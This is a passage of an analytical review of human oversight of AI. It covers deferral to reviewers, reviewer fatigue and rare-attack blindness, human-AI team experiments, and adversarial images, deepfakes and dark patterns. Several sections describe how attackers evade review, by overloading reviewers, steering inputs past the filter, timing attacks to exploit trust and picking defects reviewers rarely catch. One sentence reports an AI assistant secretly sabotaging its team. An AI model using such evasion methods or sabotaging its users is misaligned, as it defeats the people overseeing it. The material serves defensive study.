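Choosing what to pass on is the subject of research on *learning to defer*, in which a system learns when to leave a decision to a person. The simplest method defers whenever the AI's confidence is low. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) recounts how Madras and colleagues improved on this in 2018 by taking the person's own error rate into account, since there is no point in deferring a hard case to someone who will also get it wrong. For each case, let g be the probability that the AI keeps the decision. The system then learns to minimise the average of

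(1 − g)·[person is wrong] + g·[AI is wrong]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Deferral gives the person the whole decision on the cases passed on, so it amounts to final say over part of the stream.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) later added limits on workload by dividing cases into batches, such as a day's work, and capping the number each expert can handle in each batch. Limiting only the monthly average would not be enough, because people can't make up on a quiet day for cases they had no time to read on a busy one, and an attacker has a reason to choose the busy day.

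Most of these models treat the person's accuracy as constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) lets it vary with the number of cases already handled. In one example curve, accuracy rises from 80% to 95% as the person warms up, then falls towards 50%. The paper's system learns to defer less as the expert tires. In tests with only simulated experts, it was more accurate than earlier methods that deferred the same share of cases.

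If reviewing wears people out, sending them more cases can make a system less safe. Turan simulates this with 125 actions of the kind a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the guard sent 64% of actions to this reviewer, 42% of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent all of them, 57% got through. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The assumption is severe, since the reviewer falls from perfect to 20% reliability within 40 reviews of starting to tire. A person who tired more slowly could review more cases before extra ones did harm.

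### Rare attacks

People miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe and colleagues established this in a visual search experiment, where people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have since found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

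A good filter makes this worse because it lowers the share of harmful actions among those the reviewer sees, here from 1% to 0.1%. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, use the term "prevalence paradox" for the finding that people are more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation removes more of them. Their participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, and attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. They also suggest that an adversary could deliberately create this state.

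If rarity halves the reviewer's catch rate, from 60% to 30%, 7 harms remain instead of 4. The effect on wrong vetoes depends on why the catch rate fell. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demand much more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, but that their ability to tell targets from other things doesn't reliably change. A reviewer who shifts in this way also vetoes fewer harmless actions. Under the usual assumption that the evidence follows a normal distribution, wrong vetoes would fall from 2% to about 0.23% of harmless actions, or from 198 to 23. The more reluctant reviewer therefore allows 3 more harms but makes 175 fewer wrong vetoes, which is a net loss only if one harm is worse than about 58 wrong vetoes.

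Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, based on an experiment with 60 people (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). A reviewer whose mind wanders half the time, and who approves everything while it does, would catch half as many harms and make half as many wrong vetoes. That reviewer would still make 33 wrong vetoes for each harm prevented, so the ratio would not improve to offset the extra harms.

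These results come mostly from people searching images, and few of the studies that Caruso and colleagues collected tested rates below 1%, let alone 0.1%. There are also signs of publication bias. The effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and reviewers of an agent's actions seldom get that feedback. The laboratory figures may therefore overstate the problem.

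It is also hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts. The one that worked gave people occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback. An organisation could imitate this by planting mock attacks among the actions under review. But the bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they mainly made people more willing to report a target. In the worked example, the reviewer would catch some of the attacks they had been missing, but would also veto more legitimate actions.

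### An opponent who adapts

So far the attacker has sent a fixed mix of 100 harmful actions. A real opponent can keep trying until something works. If each attempt is an independent draw from that mix, the average number of attempts needed is one divided by the share of actions that get through.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that get through | Average attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 10% | 10 |
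| Veto-only review, independent errors | 4% | 25 |
| Veto-only review, correlated errors | 9% | 11 |
| Final say, independent errors on the filter's misses | 22% | 4.5 |

Once an attack has worked, the opponent can repeat it. If the filter and the reviewer respond the same way each time, all 100 harmful actions get through, with or without the reviewer. Against such an opponent, the reviewer only lengthens the search for an attack that works. This helps most if defenders notice the failed attempts and act on them.

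The opponent can also exploit how cases are divided between the filter and the reviewer. If it finds inputs that the filter confidently classifies as harmless, they never reach a reviewer who sees only the tenth of cases the filter is least sure about. Then s is 0 and the reviewer prevents nothing, however skilled. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers can steer cases to the wrong decision-maker or overload one of them, and proposes a more robust way to train such systems.

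An attacker can overload a reviewer without knowing how the filter works if the filter refers most actions to the reviewer. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a series of routine ones. When the filter referred 88% of routine actions, sending 50 of them was enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When it referred 26%, the attack never succeeded until the attacker sent about 100. This result depends on the same steep fatigue curve as before.

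Research on attacks against AI has mostly ignored the person checking the AI. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an AI, and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They point out that if a person can still step in, fooling the AI is not enough for an attack to succeed. But people rely on an AI more after it has been right and less after it has been wrong, so an opponent can time attacks to exploit this.

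In the simulation, which covers ten decisions, the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 90%. Two attacks did more damage than a larger number of attacks, because repeated errors led the person to stop relying on the AI. The attacker's best plan was to attack once at the start and once at the end, with enough correct answers in between to restore the person's trust.

In a simpler case with a single attack, the result depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. Suppose the AI errs on 20% of decisions and the person on 10%, a successful attack counts as one wrong decision, and the person takes over for good after it. Over ten decisions, an attack on the first leads to 1.9 wrong decisions on average, one from the attack and 0.9 from the person's nine decisions. An attack on the last leads to 2.8, because the AI makes the first nine. With no attack, the AI would make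 2 wrong decisions, so the early attack reduces errors by handing the remaining decisions to the more accurate person.

If the AI instead errs 10% of the time and the person 20%, the opponent does best to attack early. An attack at the start produces 2.8 wrong decisions and an attack at the end 1.9, compared with 1 when there is no attack. The early attack does more damage because the person then distrusts the AI and makes further errors. Fan and colleagues also assume that an attack can never deceive the person directly and that the person's ordinary errors are independent of the AI's. Both assumptions make oversight look better. An opponent who can fool the person and the AI with the same input doesn't need to influence how much the person trusts the AI.

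## Experiments on human-AI teams with no attacker

In the model above, a reviewer's value depends on how many of the AI's errors the reviewer catches and how many of its correct answers the reviewer overturns. Researchers have run many experiments on people working with AI, nearly always without an attacker. These experiments show how much oversight raises or lowers accuracy under ordinary conditions. If a reviewer makes an AI less accurate on ordinary cases, oversight has to stop enough attacks to make up for that loss.

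### The average over 106 experiments

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of the 5,126 papers they found, covering 106 experiments and 370 effects. On average, the teams did worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

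Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between participants. It includes a small correction for small samples. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean that the team scored 2.3 points lower, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 3.9 points lower. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

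This figure measures synergy, so it doesn't show whether adding a person improves AI. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the paper, says that the teams did not surpass AI working alone. But in the paper's supplement, the teams had an average g of +0.30 compared with the AI alone, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.62, which is compatible with a fair-sized gain or with none. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat the AI alone in 165 comparisons and fell short in 150. The published studies may also favour the teams, since results for this comparison were spread less symmetrically than those for synergy, which can be a sign of publication bias.

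### When the AI is better than the person

The average of +0.30 combines opposite results for cases where the AI was better alone and cases where the human was. The results also depended on the type of task.

| Experiments | Effects | Synergy (g) | Gain over AI alone (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.53 |
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +2.20 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.22 (not significant) |
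| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 (not significant) | +1.07 |

Adding a person helped greatly when the AI was weaker than the person, but made the results moderately worse when the AI was better. AI systems have improved a great deal since mid-2023, so the AI is probably better than the person more often now than it was in the sample.

In decision tasks, such as spotting deepfakes or diagnosing patients, people chose from set options or gave a number. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text. Approving or blocking an agent's command is a decision, so the better results on creation tasks are weak evidence about oversight.

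In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI alone scored 73% and the human-AI team scored 69%. For every 100 reviews, people made four more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. For example, if they corrected 9 of the AI's 27 errors, they also made 13 of its 73 correct answers wrong. To match the AI's score while correcting 9 errors, they would have had to keep about 88% of its correct answers.

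People judging the reviews without AI scored 55%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. People working with the AI scored 69%. They would have got the same score by accepting the AI's answer on a random 78% of the reviews and using their own judgment on the rest, so they were no better than chance at choosing when to overrule it.

On the bird pictures, picking at random between the AI's answers and people's own would give a score between 73% and 81%. The team scored 90%, so people must have been good at telling when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging whose answer to use. That would explain the pattern in the table, but they did not test it directly.

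In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated the predictions as independent of their own information. Someone who makes the second mistake takes agreement with the AI as stronger confirmation than it is, which is dangerous when the person and the AI tend to miss the same cases.

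In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results mostly apply to that arrangement. A reviewer who could only veto the AI's output could not have made some of these errors.

### Can people learn when to trust the AI?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy* that the average is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 studies. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies had conditions with feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effects.

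Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when people also saw explanations of the AI's answers, with average synergy of 0.30 with feedback (interval −0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without it (−0.48 to −0.11). Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was reliable.

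This evidence is suggestive at best, because only 24 effects combined explanations with feedback and no study compared the same task with and without feedback. Other features of those studies could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

What people learn also matters. In three studies with data on each case, participants came to agree more with an AI that outperformed them, provided they had useful signals to go on. Agreeing more removes the loss from wrong overrides, but to do better than the AI alone, people also have to learn to recognise its errors. This requires accurate and prompt feedback, which a reviewer who approves a well-hidden attack doesn't get, because the approval looks correct to them.

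### Confident reviewers and silent defects

In most of these experiments, people labeled images or texts. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to the oversight of agents. Its 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two more. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

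Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%) in the agent's code. Without them, all 71 would have remained, so the human check clearly helped on these tasks. The overall gain also depends on whether people damaged correct code and how long they took. Participants who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it.

In 34 of the 43 failures, the reviewers who missed defects rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation therefore couldn't find most of the bad approvals by asking reviewers which ones they doubted.

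Carelessness explains only part of this. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check. But in 23 cases they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. An agent that misread a requirement while writing the code may well misread it again while checking.

In a billing task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total, but it ignored them. Rerunning the example didn't necessarily reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases. In five of these they didn't see what the evidence meant, and in four more they saw the problem but failed to fix it.

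Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents was not associated with fixing more of them.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of silent defects before seeing these results and 51% after. They checked about as often as before but targeted their checks better. This fits the argument about learning, although practice may have contributed, and one participant said the results made them suspect a trap in the questions. Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from six people, so it could easily be due to chance.

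Participants may have caught a larger share of defects than they would at work. A third of the tasks had silent defects and another third had obvious ones, far more than a developer would normally see, and people miss more problems when problems are rare. But some participants said they checked less because nothing was at stake, which may have lowered the share they caught.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

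Several experiments have tested whether a human-AI team can outperform the AI alone, either through learning to defer, which trains the system to choose which cases to hand to a human, or through a simpler rule that hands over only the cases where the AI is uncertain.

In 2023, Hemmer and colleagues trained an image classifier that also estimated how likely a person was to label each image correctly. The classifier labeled an image itself when its own confidence was higher than that estimate. In a 2025 Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had an AI check the accuracy of each of 1,918 AI-written sentences 50 times. When 62% or fewer of its valid answers about a sentence agreed, they used the majority vote of several people instead.

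In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried similar rules with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on a wider mix of questions, including science, long documents and detecting deception. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gain in percentage points.

| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | Combined | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemmer and colleagues, images | 67 | 75 | 84 | +9 |
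| Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | 80.6 | 87.7 | 89.3 | +1.6 |
| The same, with evidence shown to people | not comparable | 87.7 | 91.3 | +3.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, mixed questions | 49.9 | 68.9 | 69.3 | +0.4 |

The human-AI team did best every time, even though the AI was better than the people overall. In the fact-checking study, people judged 280 of the sentences and were right on 71.3% of them. The AI was right on 60.5% of the same sentences, so using people's verdicts gave about 30 more correct answers.

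People did better still when they could see the web searches and quotations that the AI had gathered, without its conclusions. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did worse on the sentences it had got wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a similar problem among clinicians, who chose the right treatment 50% of the time when they saw inaccurate AI predictions and 55% of the time when the system withheld them. But withholding predictions also increased false negatives.

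The gains in fact-checking may be somewhat overstated. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result. Some of the people who worked with the evidence had also taken part in earlier rounds, and practice improved accuracy. In a later round, individuals working without help averaged 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Sending them the uncertain cases still beat the AI alone, at 90.3%, but the evidence no longer helped. Each human verdict also required several people, which few organisations could afford for every doubtful case.

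The gain of 0.4 points on mixed questions amounts to about four questions out of 952, too few to distinguish from chance. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have added only about nine points. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. All the participants were laypeople, and experts might have contributed more.

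In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran 24 matches of a question-answering game in which 23 skilled players decided for themselves when to rely on AI teammates. The teams did better than either the players or the AI alone. Yet when a player and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was little better than chance at predicting who was right. A rule that used this confidence to choose between their answers would therefore have done badly, since the choice matters only when they disagree.

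The benefit of sending cases to people also shrinks as the AI improves. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people and OpenAI's GPT-4o classify statements as true or false. Automating the cases where the AI was confident and giving people the rest was significantly more accurate than full automation. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated that with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would still send some cases to people, but far fewer, and would have a negligible advantage over full automation. The estimate uses the earlier data on people, not a new experiment, and covers only one fairly easy kind of fact-checking.

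### Accidental errors and chosen ones

All these figures are averages over errors that no opponent selected. The silent defects come closest to an attack, because the researchers designed them to pass the checks. Participants fixed 39% of these on average, but the rate varied widely between defects. They fixed the billing defect in 9 of 12 cases. In another task, the agent's code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back, and only 1 participant in 12 fixed it. An attacker who knew this would use only defects of the second kind, and the fix rate would then be 8% instead of 39%.

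Sending uncertain cases to people has a similar weakness, since it works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. On the three sets of questions about deception, Xu and colleagues found that the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so the system could not identify which cases to send to people. People could have helped with some of them. In one of the sets, they noticed social manipulation that the AI missed, although they missed technical threats that it detected.

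But experiments without an attacker could also underestimate how much people would help against one. AI often makes accidental errors on cases that are hard for everyone. Xu and colleagues, for example, found that many questions the AI got wrong were difficult for people too. An attacker, however, can make an AI fail on a case that a person finds easy, such as a stop sign with a few stickers on it. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may be harder to fool than AI in general, but did not test this.

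## Experiments with manipulated images, videos and web pages

In some experiments, researchers alter an image, a video or a web page to mislead an AI system or its user, then test whether people notice. Few of these experiments measure the same AI with and without a person, so readers often have to calculate the gain over AI alone from the published figures. Some of the earliest experiments used medical scans.

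### Altered medical images

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained a model to detect cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays). They then built software that added cancerous tissue to healthy images and removed it from cancerous ones. Of the 363 test images the model had originally classified correctly, 251 (69.1%) fooled it after they were altered. Removing cancerous tissue fooled the model more often (42 of 44 images) than adding it (209 of 319).

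Five radiologists then judged 436 images, half of them altered, as real, not real or uncertain. Next they studied 100 real images side by side with their altered versions, then judged 440 new images. The table gives the results in per cent. A "doubted" image is a real one that the radiologist judged not real or uncertain.

| Radiologist (years of experience) | Altered images spotted | Real images doubted | Spotted after training | Doubted after training |
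|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29 | 6 | 30 | 15 |
| 2 (13) | 51 | 35 | 65 | 51 |
| 3 (12) | 35 | 0 | 51 | 3 |
| 4 (7) | 71 | 6 | 70 | 5 |
| 5 (under 1) | 44 | 39 | 27 | 35 |

Before training, the radiologists spotted between 29% and 71% of the altered images, and their performance on real images also varied. Radiologist 5 spotted 44% of the fakes but also doubted 39% of the real images, which is little better than guessing. Radiologists 2 and 5 had the lowest overall accuracy even though they spent 100 and 136 minutes on the first set, about twice as long as the others.

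On average, training raised the share of fakes spotted from 46% to 49% and the share of real images doubted from 17% to 22%. So training mostly made the group more suspicious. Radiologist 3 is the exception, spotting 16 percentage points more of the fakes while doubting only 3 points more of the real images.

False alarms would matter more in a hospital, where altered images are presumably very rare. If one image in 1,000 were altered, Radiologist 4 would doubt about 84 real images for every fake spotted. Radiologist 3, before training, spotted half as many fakes but doubted at most one of 218 real images, so would doubt at most 13 for every fake spotted. A hospital might reasonably prefer Radiologist 3's record.

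The study doesn't show how much a radiologist would have improved the model's results. The radiologists judged whether images were real and made no diagnoses. They also saw a random selection of altered images, including some that may not have fooled the model. If they had done equally well on the 251 altered images that fooled the model, the average radiologist would have spotted about 115 of them.

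*CT-GAN* (2019), an earlier study of lung scans, did test diagnosis. Both teams designed their alterations to look plausible to a doctor, but the three radiologists in the lung study did not know at first that anyone had altered the scans. They diagnosed 80 patients. The researchers had added cancer to 30 of the scans, removed it from another 30 and left 20 unchanged. The table shows how many patients' true condition each radiologist diagnosed correctly, with the last row giving the result for a screening model that had won a major competition in 2017.

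| | Cancer added (30) | Cancer removed (30) | Unaltered (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 1 | 2 | 19 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Screening model | 0 | 4 | 20 |

The model got 56 of the 60 altered scans wrong, and a radiologist checking its work could have corrected at most four of these errors. The radiologist's and the model's errors were extremely correlated because the attack changed the evidence both relied on, so a skilled reading of the scan led to the wrong answer.

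The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The warning reduced the attack's success rate for added cancers from about 99% to 70%, but it hardly helped with removed cancers. The radiologists recognised 2 of 30 removals and reported 5 that had not happened.

People were much better at detecting crude fakes. When the researchers pasted pictures of real tumours into ten healthy scans, one radiologist identified all ten as fake, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. Human overseers may therefore force attackers to take more care, even if they cannot stop attackers who do.

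Both studies attacked models that are now years out of date, and so is the software that made the alterations. The main remedy that *CT-GAN* proposes is less dated. A scanner can add a digital signature to each scan so that the viewing software detects any later change. This protects both the radiologist and the AI without relying on anyone to notice the alteration.

### Changes too small to see

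Some attacks change an image's pixels too slightly to alter its visible content, but in a pattern that misleads a model. Zhou and colleagues expect radiologists to catch these attacks easily, though they did not test this, because the model's answer would contradict what the image shows. A radiologist who reads the image independently and sees a tumour has good reason to overrule a model that reports a healthy breast. This is the most favourable case for oversight, since the attack works only on the AI.

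Two experiments from 2018 examined whether such changes affect people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that people who saw images only briefly were less accurate on the altered versions. To check whether the changes had simply made the images noisier, the researchers also flipped the pattern of changes upside down before adding it, and they concluded that the pattern itself mattered. A reviewer in a hurry may therefore share some of the machine's errors, even on attacks designed for machines.

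*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) asked people to work out which wrong label a fooled machine had given. In one test, the attack changed only 2% of the pixels, near the edge of the picture, and 87% of participants picked the machine's label more often than chance. Participants were trying to identify the machine's answer, not give their own, so this doesn't mean that the images fooled them. The result suggests that people have some sense of how a machine might go wrong, which could help an overseer who thinks to use it.

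Later work on medical images has tested software as the checker. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, made small pixel changes to three kinds of scan. These changes cut the accuracy of their cancer models from 75% to 26% on CT scans, from 76% to 24% on mammograms and from 92% to 8% on brain scans. Their best detector told altered images from clean ones with 100% accuracy on CT scans and mammograms and 90% on brain scans.

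The detector also improved the cancer model's diagnoses. On a set of CT images, half of them altered, the model was right 51% of the time. When the detector first removed the images it flagged as altered, accuracy rose to 76%, about the same as on clean images.

These detectors often missed very small changes, although those changes did less damage to the diagnosis. They were also trained on attacks closely related to the ones in the test, so the results don't show how well they would detect an unfamiliar attack. Still, a hospital that wants protection against this kind of attack should compare a radiologist with such a detector, not only with an unprotected model.

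### People and software as deepfake detectors

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with a neural network, often to show a person doing or saying something that never happened. Much of the research on people and machines as detectors builds on *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), which compared people with the winning model from a deepfake detection contest that drew 2,116 teams.

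In the second experiment, participants watched short videos one at a time, half of them fake. The 304 recruited participants were right on 66% of the 50 videos drawn from the contest, and the model on 80%. People recognised 57% of the fakes and the model 84%, but the two did about equally well on real videos. The average of the recruited participants' answers on each video was right 76% of the time, close to the model's 80%.

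In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with about 4,100 students in two studies, one using still pictures of faces and the other using videos from the same contest collection. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Material | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues, videos | 66 | 80 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, faces | 49 | 97 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, videos | 63 | 49 |

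People were about equally accurate on videos in both papers, but the software was considerably more accurate than people in the first and no better than guessing in the second. This is probably because the contest winner had trained on videos from the same collection as the test, while Pehlivanoglu and colleagues deliberately chose video detectors that had not. The better of their two detectors labelled 86% of the real videos as fake.

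The same thing happens with sound. *Warning*, a 2023 study of fake speech, measured how often people and detectors would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip. Guessing would score 50%. People scored 74%. Detectors scored 100% on material like their training data but 25% on unfamiliar material, where they often mistook genuine clips for fakes.

An attacker can choose a method that the defender's detector has never seen, so the low scores on unfamiliar material are the better guide to performance under attack. People's steady but mediocre judgment is more useful there than their average accuracy suggests. People were no help with the faces, however, where they took 69% of the fakes for real. All the videos come from a collection released around 2020, so current deepfakes may be harder for people too.

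People also make different mistakes from detectors, as they must to be useful overseers. *Deepfake detection* (2020) found that two detectors struggled with some fakes that people found very easy. Groh and colleagues included fake videos of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, which the contest-winning model gave a 2% and 8% probability of being fake. Most participants did better than the model on these videos, perhaps because they knew something about the two leaders. Showing videos upside down or with parts of the face hidden hurt people's performance but mostly left the model's unchanged.

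All these participants knew that they were looking for fakes. People tested in *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) had no such warning and were right only 51% of the time. However, as Groh's recruited participants watched more videos, they became more likely to call any video fake. By their last video they were about 18% better at recognising fakes and 18% worse at recognising real videos, with no overall improvement. Training the radiologists had a similar effect.

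### When people see the model's verdict

Groh's participants gave a first answer, then saw the model's estimate of the probability that the video was fake, and could change their answer. *Diverse Misinformation* reports that their accuracy after seeing the estimate was 73%, compared with 65% for the model alone, which would be a gain of 8 percentage points.

But 65% was the model's score on the contest's full test set of 4,000 videos. On the 50 videos the participants judged, it scored 80%. Compared with that score, adding a person lowered accuracy by about 7 points. Groh and colleagues conclude that participants who saw the model's prediction were more accurate than either people or the model alone. This may hold for the averaged answers of a crowd, but individual participants don't seem to have been as accurate as the model.

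Participants took a median of 22 seconds to give their first answer and 3 seconds to decide whether to change it. When the model was wrong, seeing its prediction often made them less accurate.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions to measure how people respond to right and wrong AI advice. The datasets included Groh's deepfakes, hotel reviews and skin cancer diagnoses. When the AI disagreed with them, people who were wrong switched to its correct answer only 34% of the time, and people who were right kept their answer 80% of the time. This tendency to stay with their own answer protects people from a compromised AI, but it also loses much of the benefit of a sound one.

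The paper proposes that a person judge each case without seeing the AI's answer. If the two disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides. The researchers simulated this by recombining answers that people had already given without help. On the deepfakes, this method was 4.6 points more accurate than showing people the AI's verdict, but it needed the second person in 42% of cases.

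This advantage depends on the AI usually being right, as it was in 77% of cases across the ten datasets. When the AI was wrong, as it is when an attack succeeds, the tie-break was about 12 points less accurate than showing people the AI's verdict, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that people working alone are right 66% of the time, as Groh's recruited participants were, whether or not the model is right. Suppose also that they respond to its verdicts at the average rates that Berger and colleagues found. The accuracy of each arrangement, in per cent, is then:

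| | Model alone | Person who sees the verdict | Tie-break by a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the model is right | 100 | 78 | 88 |
| Cases where the model is wrong | 0 | 53 | 44 |

A person who sees the model's verdict is 22 points less accurate than the model on cases it gets right and 53 points more accurate on cases it gets wrong. Adding this person therefore improves overall accuracy only if the model is wrong on more than about 30% of cases. For the tie-break, the threshold is about 21%. If a model is usually 90% accurate, either form of oversight would lower accuracy in normal use and raise it during a large enough attack. Showing people the verdict works better than the tie-break once the model is wrong on more than about 54% of cases.

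These figures hold only if whatever fools the model leaves people's accuracy unchanged. That was not true of the altered lung scans, which fooled the radiologists as thoroughly as they fooled the model. The figures also count all errors as equally bad.

Overruling a good model also made results worse in a study of lie detection. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) used the same kind of score as the speech study, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An accurate model scored 0.90 alone, while people who saw its predictions scored 0.76. With a poor model, the model scored 0.54 and people scored 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance.

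One reason may be that a verdict gives people nothing they can check. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that a warning label did not help people see a video's flaws for themselves. They had to trust the warning or ignore it. If an attacker has fooled the detector, an overseer in this position cannot find out by looking harder.

There is still little direct evidence on recent deepfakes. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) sums up earlier research as showing that neither people nor detectors are fully reliable alone, and that crowds with a machine's help can outperform both. But *Fooling the Mind Twice* (November 2026) still lists as future work experiments that show people a detector's probabilities, uncertainty or reasons.

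In these studies, the model's errors were unintentional. *Learning to Lie* (2025) reports an experiment with 25 teams of students in which an AI assistant secretly worked against its team and lowered the team's scores.

### Manipulative web pages

Researchers have also tested how well people supervise an AI agent. Many websites use *dark patterns*, designs that push visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to allow data sharing. The site's owner is a mild adversary who controls what visitors see and profits from their mistakes.

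Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites modelled on shops, social media and video services, each with one manipulative design. They first had six AI agents carry out a task on each site without supervision. OpenAI's Operator, an agent from early 2025 that uses a web browser, did best. Then 22 people did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight. The supervisors watched recordings of Operator at work. They could pause a recording, let it play on to show approval, or skip the task to show disagreement.

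In the paper's table, the supervised agent did better than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks and worse in two. In the other four, everyone avoided the manipulation under both conditions. On average across the tasks, the share who avoided it rose from 72% to 85% with supervision. These results are weaker than the paper's claim that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation under supervision in 14 tasks.

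Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, and the paper reports no significance tests. The largest change was on the site with a box already ticked, where 4 of 12 people working alone avoided the manipulation, compared with 8 of 10 supervisors. That difference would just pass the usual significance test on its own, but with 16 tasks, one such result could easily occur by chance. The average over all the tasks is firmer evidence, though it still comes from only 22 people.

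The comparison is also with people working alone, so it doesn't show whether the person improved the agent's results. That depends on how Operator did by itself. It avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks, and in the other five it stopped and asked the user what to do.

In the 11 tasks that Operator handled alone, supervisors avoided the manipulation 98% of the time on average, so they had almost nothing to add. The five tasks in which Operator stopped to ask are more interesting. The table shows the percentage of people who avoided each manipulation.

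| Design | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Box already ticked | 33 | 80 |
| Confusingly worded question | 45 | 82 |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25 | 50 |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40 | 25 |
| Important information in disguise | 20 | 33 |

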